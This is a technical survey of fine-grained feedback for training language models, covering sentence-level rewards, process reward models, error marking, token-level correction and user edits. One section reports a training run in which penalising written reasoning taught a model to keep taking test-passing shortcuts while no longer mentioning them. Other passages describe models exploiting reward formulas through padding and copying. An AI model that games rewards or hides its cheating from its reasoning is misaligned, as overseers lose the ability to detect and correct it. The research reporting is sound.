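$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward that reward model $k$ assigns to unit $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the unit's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when $t = T_j^k$ and 0 otherwise. The last term is the usual per-token penalty for moving away from the reference model.

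Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly states that it takes longer, and the second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, the first sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus 0.3 for completeness at the end of the answer, for a total of 1.1. In the same example, a preference-based reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, which penalizes the true sentence as well as the false one.

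The training algorithm, PPO, bases a token's credit on the rewards that follow it, so the judgment of the first sentence adds no noise to the credit for tokens in the second.

### The same reward in a different place

Wu and colleagues' clearest evidence for the value of location comes from an experiment without human marks. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text that tends to provoke toxic replies. Perspective, a classifier trained on human judgements of toxicity, scored the text from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, 1 minus the toxicity score. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused:

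$$r_j = P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

These rewards add up to the toxicity before the first sentence minus the toxicity of the full text, because the intermediate scores cancel. Both versions therefore give a text the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differ only in how they distribute it over the text.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
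| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a larger model considers the text, and a low value suggests fluent writing. Sentence rewards lowered toxicity 1.8 times as much as a single reward, and did so faster during training, while reducing fluency far less. This is a large effect for texts of at most 48 tokens, which is room for only a few sentences. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may come from toxic text that it fails to recognise, but that applies to both versions.

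### Results on question answering

For question answering, Wu and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on 1,000 human answers. They trained one copy with the three reward models and another with a single reward model based on preferences. They also fine-tuned a model on human answers to all 3,853 training questions.

| Training | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
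|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human answers (starting model) | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| All human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Starting model plus preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Starting model plus marks | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The table's figures come from the three reward models, so they favour the system trained on those models. Human evaluators who checked 200 questions also found the fewest factual errors in the answers of the model trained on marks. They judged its answers more complete than those of the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated its answers better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even so, the preference-trained model showed no advantage in overall quality, which its training was meant to improve.

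Unlike the toxicity experiment, this comparison does not isolate the effect of location. The preference-based reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model reached 70.9% accuracy on its own, narrower question. The marks may have helped mainly by making the rewards more accurate.

The other two reward models were not very accurate either. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly and the factual model 77.8% of sentences, while pairs of workers had agreed on 83% and 92% respectively. If the mistakes were random, a 30% error rate would mean training needs about six times as many examples, which is practical when a reward model scores them.

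But the mistakes followed patterns. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 clauses on which the relevance model and the workers disagreed, and all 20 concerned background information. The factual model often made mistakes when a sentence paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, so training on its output could encourage copying.

### How the reward models compete

Longer answers tend to be more complete but less relevant. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens. The share of sentences judged factual rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of clauses judged relevant fell from 64% to 43%. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for 250 steps while completeness fell, and then both reversed.

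Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time and measured the results on their development questions.

| Reward models used | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 tokens |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 tokens |
| No factual model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 tokens |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 tokens |

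Without the relevance model, the language model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. The reward formula encourages this because each sentence judged factual adds 0.5 and any other subtracts 0.5. If 77% of sentences are judged factual, an extra sentence adds 0.27 on average, even if it isn't needed. The toxicity rewards don't have this weakness, because their total depends only on the finished text, not on the number of sentences.

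A developer who collects marks for only one type of error should expect the model to get worse in ways that nobody marked.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

In mathematics, the natural unit to mark is a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label the steps in a fine-tuned GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult benchmark.

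In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model calls the numerator $x$ and reaches $5x = 6x - 14$ after a few lines. The annotator labels each line positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative otherwise. If the next line were "x = 7", the annotator would label it negative and move on to another solution.

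Recording the position of the first mistake takes hardly any extra work, because a person has to read that far anyway to decide whether a solution is valid without relying on its final answer. Stopping there also allows a fairer comparison with **outcome supervision**, which labels only the final result. Both kinds of feedback carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong solution with 11 steps, the position of the first mistake adds at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits.

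Steps after a mistake are also hard to label. The line "the denominator is 14" follows correctly from the mistaken "x = 7", but it is false for the fraction in the problem. The words after "Er starb" in the Hazara translation are hard to label for the same reason.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions were wrong, because the researchers selected attempts that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by their current reward model. In a simulation, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution.

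The labels train a **process reward model**, which reads a solution and predicts after each step whether that step is correct. An outcome reward model, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it, predicts only whether the final answer is right. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities $p_t$ that the process reward model gives to the steps:

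$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

This slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67.

The researchers had GPT-4 attempt each of 500 test problems 1,860 times and used the process reward model to choose one attempt per problem. The chosen attempt was right for 78.2% of the problems. They also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each. The process reward model chose a right answer for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

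These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of human annotators. Process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision with every amount of data tested. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two about equally good on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

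None of these experiments used the process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They used it to choose among finished attempts, which is a milder test than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score, so it tends to expose the reward model's mistakes. The process reward model did make mistakes, such as accepting a step in which GPT-4 counted 5 ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there were 10.

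### Step labels without people

Human step labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially when annotators need expert knowledge. *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematics problems with images, describes the main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation. Like VinePPO, this method has the model finish the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer.

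The experiments in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations from each step. If each solution has ten steps, that is 1,200 continuations per question. *MM-PRM* describes tree search as the most effective variant. Tree search uses earlier results to choose which partial solutions to continue next.

This method checks final answers to produce the labels for a process reward model. Jia and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model need not be the same type as the feedback it learns from.

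The labels show whether the model can still succeed from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may notice a mistake and recover, so the mistaken step gets a good label. On a hard problem, a correct step can get a bad label. If only 5% of continuations from it succeed, all eight fail with a probability of $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$. Human annotators don't make these particular errors, so a small set of human labels is useful for checking a large automatic set.

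### Process rewards and final answers in 2026

Where a program can check the final answer, that check remains the safer basis for reinforcement learning. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a trustworthy checker is hard to fool, while a process reward model is learned and can be biased or badly calibrated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes process rewards as more informative but easier to exploit if a developer specifies them badly.

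One way to exploit them follows from adding up the rewards for the steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If step rewards are summed, ten good steps at 0.9 each total 9, while twenty mediocre steps at 0.7 each total 14. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step feedback can produce overlong or unnecessary reasoning unless it is combined with a constraint on the whole solution. Averaging the step rewards or using only the lowest removes the direct incentive to add steps.

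Process reward models can also give high scores to fluent steps in solutions that end in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a correction called PROGRS, which centres the scores of wrong solutions by subtracting their average. If their steps average 0.7, training without centring would reward most of them. With centring, a step that scored 0.8 gets 0.1 and one that scored 0.4 gets −0.3, so wrong solutions as a group gain nothing. A second correction gives less weight to erratic scores.

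PROGRS consistently raised the share of problems that models solved on a single attempt. According to its tests, the gain came from these corrections and not from adding process rewards alone.

Step scores could make training considerably more efficient, as one step-based method trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours using the final answer to decide which attempts succeeded and step scores to divide credit within and between attempts. This won't work for an essay or a legal argument, where no program can check the result. Human marks would be most valuable there, but there would also be no independent check on the reward model trained on them.

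### How well models mark errors

While developing Training with Annotations, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could mark errors in place of people. They gave the model marked translations of the same source text as examples, had it mark a new translation, and compared the result with professional marks. Its character-level F1 was 19.1 out of 100. It found 29% of the characters that people had marked, but only 14% of the characters it marked were also in the human marks, so it marked about twice as much text as people did.

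Professional translators who mark the same text independently score only about 31 to 35 against each other, so 100 is not a realistic target. But 19 is poor even by that standard. At the error rates in the training data, a program that marked every character would score 20 to 24 if the measure ignored severity. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to mark errors, and it did worse than Gemini.

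More recent open models are no better at this task. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on several kinds of marking. The best F1 on translation errors was 14.2, from Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. This test also required models to label each error's severity correctly and covered nine language pairs, so the score isn't directly comparable with Gemini's. The models ran without extended reasoning, though extended reasoning helped in some additional experiments.

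Part of the difficulty is technical, because a language model has to refer to a passage by writing more text. Asking the model for the positions of the passage's first and last characters worked badly, since models count characters unreliably. Having the model copy the text and put tags around the errors was the most robust method, but it produces long outputs.

Deciding what counts as an error is a greater problem than marking where it is. The same Gemma model scored 52.9 on grammatical errors, but almost 90 on the names of people, places and organisations, and nearly 95 on an artificial task in which it had to find specified words among many similar ones. It can therefore mark passages accurately, and it marks translation errors badly because its judgments of what is wrong differ from the annotators'.

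Yang and colleagues tested stronger models on finding the first error. Their benchmark contains 652 acceptable answers and 1,474 faulty ones, mostly Chinese descriptions of images. A model has to accept each answer or replace its first inappropriate token.

| Model | Acceptable answers it accepted | First error located | Located and replaced as the annotator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.4% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
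| GPT-6 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.4% | 18.5% | 10.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 9.7% | 21.6% | 13.7% |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first and last columns, and GPT-5.5 had the highest, at 17.1%. Even this score is low, partly because the benchmark accepts only one position and one replacement for each error. When four people corrected the same 21 answers, two of them chose the same position only 31% of the time. When they did, they chose the same replacement 69% of the time, so they agreed on both in about 21% of cases. GPT-6's 15.8% is not far below that, though it comes from a different set of answers.

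The more serious weakness, shown in the first column, is that GPT-6 accepted only about one in six of the answers that annotators had approved. Using its judgments to assign penalties would penalize a lot of acceptable text.

Process reward models have a similar problem with unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that these models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in two common training sets. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

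People still need to define what counts as an error, and automatic markers work best on coarse units. Judging whether a sentence is faulty is much easier for a reward model than finding the faulty characters. For subjective errors, developers would benefit from first testing any marker on a few hundred human-marked outputs, including some with no errors.

### When a penalty falls on the wrong text

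Random mistakes slow training down, but a penalty that consistently falls on the wrong text can teach a model to hide a problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that only passes the tests.

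Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

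If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty mostly removed evidence of shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

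A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If it keeps using the shortcut without writing about it, it still earns a good grade. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The argument is plausible for their mathematics problems, where the written steps are the solution and a bad step usually spoils it. It is weaker for agents that write down a plan and then act, because an agent can change what it writes without changing what it does. An annotator marking an agent's work should therefore mark the command the agent uses to cheat and leave unmarked the sentence where it admits to cheating.

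## Marking errors for a model to repair

A language model can supply the replacement that an error marking leaves out. For example, a person marks "starb" as an error and the model writes the repair. This produces a complete corrected sentence that a reader can use immediately and a developer can use as training data.

In *QuickEdit*, Grangier and Auli (2017) trained a translation model to rewrite a sentence without the words a user had crossed out. This raised BLEU from 40.2 to 53.4 for English-French, but a program simulated the user by comparing each translation with its reference, so the marks gave the model information about the reference.

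### Marks in the prompt

Large language models can make such repairs without special training. For *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and two co-authors at the software company SAP had Llama 13B translate software documentation from English into German. Professional translators marked the wrong words. The model then received its translation with tags around the marked words and an instruction to correct it. The prompt also contained five similar sentences from a database, each with a marked translation and a reference translation.

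In one case the model had translated "environment variable" as "Umweltvariable", using the German word for the natural environment. A translator marked the error, and the model replaced the word with "Umgebungsvariable", the usual term in computing. The database had supplied this term in one of the example sentences in the prompt.

The researchers tested this on 490 translations written by Llama, each with at least one marked word. They also had GPT-3.5 correct the same translations.

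| Task | Marked words changed | Unmarked words changed | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translations | – | – | 28.9 | 55.1 |
| Llama 13B, translating again | – | – | 29.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama 13B, correcting without marks | 7.3% | 1.8% | 29.8 | 54.6 |
| Llama 13B, correcting with marks | 14.8% | 3.6% | 30.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5, translating from scratch | – | – | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-3.5, correcting without marks | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1 | 48.4 |
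| GPT-3.5, correcting with marks | 78.4% | 13.9% | 39.3 | 48.3 |

When given the marks, Llama changed twice as many of the marked words, but also twice as many of the unmarked ones. A marked word was about four times as likely to change as an unmarked word whether or not Llama was given the marks, so the marks led it to edit more, but not more selectively. Some unmarked words have to change, for example when a new noun needs a different article. Still, Llama left 85% of the marked words unchanged, which explains why BLEU rose by only 0.3 points over correcting without marks.

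GPT-3.5 had less to gain from the marks, because it already changed 77% of the marked words without being given the marks. They helped mainly by reducing its changes to unmarked words.

Three of the authors also checked Llama's repairs by hand. They judged 32% of the repairs made without marks to be correct, and 67% of those made with marks. But they had picked the 100 sentences with the most changes to marked words, so the 67% applies to cases where Llama acted on the marks, which it usually didn't. They agreed less about the repairs made with marks (alpha of 0.55, versus 0.82 without), partly because some of these fixed only part of the problem.

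### Noticing an error and being able to fix it

To repair an error, a model has to notice it and then find something better:

$$P(\text{repair}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{repair} \mid \text{notice})$$

Marking an error can raise a model's chance of noticing it to nearly 1 but does little for the model's chance of fixing it once noticed. Marks should therefore help most when a model overlooks errors that it could fix.

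In one mathematics experiment, GPT-4o-mini failed to fix about 80% of its wrong solutions even when it was shown where the errors were. The experiment, from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), gave the model up to three attempts to correct each solution. It succeeded on 16.9% of them when told only that the solution was wrong, 19.9% when a detection model had marked the suspected errors, and 20.3% when given the reference error locations. Location mattered more on the first attempt, where the corresponding rates were 8.5%, 11.4% and 14.4%, so good marks reduced the number of attempts needed.

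A user's complaint in a chat can work like an error marking. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a user had objected to an answer, and had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the objection and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without it and 53% with it. The smaller model gained more but still failed in almost half the cases when it saw the objection.

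These rates are rough because an automatic judge decided whether a revision had solved the problem, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). The judge was much more reliable on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged (a kappa of 0.81). On those answers, simulated feedback raised the rates from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one, so the pattern still holds. Some of the feedback included the solution, which gives the model more information than a mark would.

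### Chains of improvements

Repairs can also become training data. In a method by CH-Wang and colleagues, a model rewrites one disliked passage at a time, and each step becomes a preference pair. Answers averaged 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones. Typical complaints were that a passage was too wordy or misrepresented its source. Llama 3.1 8B had written the answers and then rewrote them with the source document and all the feedback in its prompt. If a step changed too much, a program discarded the whole chain of rewrites and the model tried again. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 steps.

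The researchers compared the stepwise pairs with ordinary preferences between two separate answers, with pairs from only the first step of each chain, and with pairs of the original answer and its final version. Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers from the resulting models. The Elo scores below are rescaled Bradley-Terry rewards, and a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

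| Training data | Elo | Difference from the top model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final versions only, ordinary fine-tuning | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary preferences | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| First step of each chain | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and final version | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Steps, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All 1,303 steps | 1634 | – |

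The model trained on all steps has an expected win rate of 73% against the one trained on ordinary preferences, a barely significant difference. Its expected win rate against the model trained on originals and final versions is 53%, which could easily be chance. An automatic judge made 2,898 further comparisons and also found no significant difference among the top three models. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on marks and rewrites, but not that splitting a rewrite into steps is worth the extra work.

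Ordinary fine-tuning on the final repaired answers did not improve the model, but the same answers were very useful as the preferred half of a pair. Most of a repaired answer is text the model had already written, so imitating all of it teaches the model little. Pairing the original and repaired answers focuses training on the passages that changed.

This focus also causes problems in training. When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on the stepwise pairs with standard DPO, the model sometimes broke down completely. They cite earlier findings of "likelihood displacement", in which training on very similar pairs lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one.

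The earlier DPO example may help explain why similar pairs are difficult. The two log-ratios had to differ by about 22, which two long answers could achieve through small changes in the probabilities of many tokens. If the answers instead differ in a single word, and the preferred word already has a probability of 0.3, raising that to 1 contributes only $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$. If the shared text contributes nothing, the remaining 20.8 must come from making the rejected word about a billion times less likely. DPO then keeps lowering the probability of a word the model has already stopped using, much as negative likelihood does.

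CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses and chose the one that worked best on separate validation data. They used DPO for ordinary preferences and APO-down for the rewritten answers. APO-down is a relative of DPO that controls how the probability of each answer changes, not only the difference between them.

### Correcting the first wrong token

With onPanda, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, the annotator both locates the error and starts the repair. The annotator replaces the first unsuitable token with one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives, or types the right text if none fits, and the model rewrites everything that follows. In one example, the annotator clicks to change "triangles" to "shapes" and later types "trapezoid" because it isn't on the list.

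In the Hazara sentence, the annotator would replace "starb" with "tötete" and let the model rewrite the rest. The method can also repair omissions. If the article were still missing, the annotator could click on "Hazara" and choose "der", and the model would probably continue with "Hazara".

Text is **on-policy** if the model being trained generated it. Text produced with onPanda is nearly on-policy, since the model samples every token except the few that the annotator replaces. This matters because people who edit a text often add their own phrasing, as annotators did in the 2020 translation study, and the model learns that phrasing along with the correction.

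Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the perplexity of the finished text under the original model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

| Text | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh outputs of the model | 1.171 | – |
| Best of four outputs, chosen by ranking | 1.161 | −0.8% |
| Token-level correction | 1.181 | +0.9% |
| Post-editing | 1.596 | +36.3% |

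Perplexity varies by about 2.8% among outputs for the same prompt, so the corrected texts were indistinguishable from the model's own by this measure. The 36% rise in perplexity understates the effect of post-editing. The average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, roughly tripled, from about 0.16 to 0.47.

StepFun, the company that developed the tool, has also used it regularly, for about 132,000 annotation sessions. In the responses that annotators accepted, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators selected 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. The model's share was larger in longer responses. An average image description had 207 generated tokens and fewer than 3 from the annotator, while an average audio response had 35 and a little over 2.

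These advantages depend on errors being rare. If every second phrase needs fixing, the annotator ends up writing the text. The data are also on-policy only for the model that took part in the annotation, and become less so as training changes that model.

More importantly, Yang and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the corrections. Their low perplexity is a good reason to expect the corrections to be useful training data, but post-edited text might still teach a model more because it differs more from what the model already does. The team is working on a counterpart of DPO for single tokens. It will have to avoid the problem that CH-Wang and colleagues had with near-identical pairs, since its pairs will differ by only one token.

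### The same idea without an annotator

Some training evidence comes from mathematics. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotator with the model, which compares its failed solution with a human-written reference solution to find its first wrong step. The model then rewrites only that step and continues from there.

The researchers tried this on 334 problems that had each gone unsolved in 128 attempts. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer from different starting points.

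| Starting point | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% |
| The solution up to the first error | 0.073% |
| The same, plus the wrong step | 0.071% |
| The same beginning, plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% |
| The same beginning, plus a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% |

Deleting the wrong step and trying again from that point made no difference. A good replacement step made success 22 times as likely as continuing from the error, but most of that gain disappeared when the model had no reference solution. On problems this hard, knowing where the error is has almost no value unless a person or model can also supply a good next step. This favours letting the annotator type the fix, as onPanda does, over a mark that leaves the whole repair to the model.

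The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the correct beginnings and replacement steps, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose by nearly 14% over the original model. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned model was a far better starting point for it than the alternatives the researchers tried. It is not yet known whether human corrections to image descriptions or essays would work as well.

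### Edits that people make anyway

Users of writing assistants often correct a draft because they need the finished text, so the developer gets their edits for free. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit contains three kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to imitate, it is preferred to the draft, and the number of changes shows how bad the draft was.

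They tested the first two on emails and summaries. A language model with hidden style preferences simulated the users. Thorough users edited a draft to meet all of their preferences, while partial users edited it to meet only some. After training, every model wrote for a thorough user, and the table shows how much that user changed the draft, relative to its length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
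|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked well for summaries when the edits were thorough but hardly worked when they were partial, because a half-corrected summary is a poor example to copy. A half-corrected summary is still better than the draft, so the pair remains valid as a preference. But models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and DPO training on thoroughly edited summaries gave worse results than no training. The combined loss produced by far the best summaries, but not the best emails.

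The paper's theory describes the limit of imitation. Suppose the user turns any draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least $\gamma$. If $\pi$ is the distribution of the model's drafts, $q \circ \pi$ that of the edited texts and $\pi^*$ the ideal one, then under the paper's assumptions about users

$$\|q \circ \pi - \pi^*\| \le (1-\gamma)\,\|\pi - \pi^*\|$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, up to 80% of the distance to the ideal can remain after editing. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't remove that distance, because a model that imitates them perfectly is only as good as the edited texts.

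Another problem with expert edits is that they may contain information the model had no way of knowing. A doctor correcting an AI-written note may add a test result or something the patient said, for example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes from one medical documentation product contain such additions. A model trained to write them learns to state facts for which it has no evidence.

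Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match the summaries that clinicians had written. Training on these edits made three models' summaries more similar to the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers first undid the edits that the records didn't support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners found the original model's summaries better grounded than those of the model trained on raw edits for eight of ten patients. They found the summaries of the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the original model's for nine of the ten.

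The filter also used GPT-5.5, and its judgments matched those of clinicians on about 78% of the edits they checked for one of the models. Some additions may also have seemed unsupported only because the dataset was missing notes.

Marking partly avoids this problem. A doctor who marks a wrong dose adds no private knowledge to the text, and the model has to write the repair from the records it was given. But if the right dose isn't in the records, the model may invent one.

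### When the repair is wrong

A model can fail by ignoring the mark, as Llama usually did. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that newer models also often fail to make full use of outside feedback. It ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the difficulty of the reasoning, but did not find the cause, and the fixes it tried helped only modestly.

A mark can also be ambiguous. If an annotator marks "Hazara" because the article before it is missing, the model may change the name instead. QuickEdit bans a crossed-out word from the entire new sentence, so crossing out one wrong "der" would also prevent a correct "der" elsewhere. CH-Wang and colleagues collected reasons for the marks, which should prevent some misunderstandings, but they did not test rewriting without the reasons.

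If a model chooses where to start a repair, it may keep an earlier error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located the first error in their own reasoning, and stronger models judged the text before that point to be free of errors in about 63% of cases. In the other 37%, the model would continue from text that already contained an error. The study also found that errors were harder to locate by token than by reasoning step.

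Bad repairs do more harm in training than in use, where a reader may notice them. If a third of the rewrites were worse than the originals, a third of the preference pairs would rank the worse text higher. By the earlier formula for random mistakes, training would need about $1/(1-2\times 0.33)^2 \approx 9$ times as many pairs. This is pessimistic, since many failed repairs are probably about as bad as the originals. But CH-Wang and colleagues concede that they don't know whether each step improved the answer. A version halfway through a chain may be worse than the original because its style or aims have become inconsistent.

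One remedy is to generate several repairs and select the best. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on paragraphs that expert writers had edited, along with a second model that finds and rewrites weak phrases. For each of 100 drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and discarded those that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining version and the highest-scoring one. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The random version was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from selecting the version with the highest score.

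The reward model gave the writers' preferred text the higher score 66% of the time, or 72% when the scores were more than a point apart. Each additional expert edit raised a paragraph's score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

General-purpose judges are less dependable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at damaged answers where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, preferred that revision 81% of the time when the small model had written both revisions, but only 55% when the large model had. The judge evidently also had trouble seeing the errors that the large model could not find by itself.

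That judge was given only the question and the two revisions. The judge that agreed well with people on the damaged answers was also given a description of how to fix the error. A model that checks repairs should therefore get the annotator's mark and reason as well as the new text. The annotator can also check the repair. This happens automatically in onPanda, where annotators read what the model wrote after the last correction before they accept a response.

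## Dividing an annotation budget between kinds of feedback

A developer who pays annotators by the hour has to decide how to divide their time between marking errors and correcting them. Marking a sentence costs less than correcting it, but the model may also learn less from a marked sentence, so the right division depends on how large that loss is compared with the savings.

### A break-even calculation

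In the 2020 translation study, marking a sentence took about 10 seconds and correcting one about 50. Ten hours therefore buy 3,600 marked sentences or 720 corrected ones. If every sentence of a kind adds the same amount to the model's quality, marking is the better use of the time whenever

$$\frac{\text{gain per marked sentence}}{\text{gain per corrected sentence}} > \frac{10}{50} = \frac{1}{5}$$

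Usually, though, the thousandth sentence teaches a model less than the first. Suppose $n$ corrected sentences improve the model by $a\,n^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and the same number of marked sentences achieves a fraction $q$ of that improvement. For the same money the developer gets five times as many marked sentences, so marking wins if

$$q\,a\,(5n)^k > a\,n^k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 5^{-k}$$

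The threshold is 20% without diminishing returns ($k=1$), 45% if gains grow with the square root of the data, and 58% if they grow with the cube root. It rises because marking's advantage is mainly that the same budget covers more sentences, and with diminishing returns those extra sentences add less.

The 2020 results allow a rough estimate of the real threshold. One fifth of the corrections improved TER by 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for all of them, so markings had to produce at least 58% of the gain from corrections on the same number of sentences. On BLEU, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points, which puts the threshold at 29%. Markings produced about 100% of the gain from corrections on both scores, although training on unmarked output produced much of that gain.

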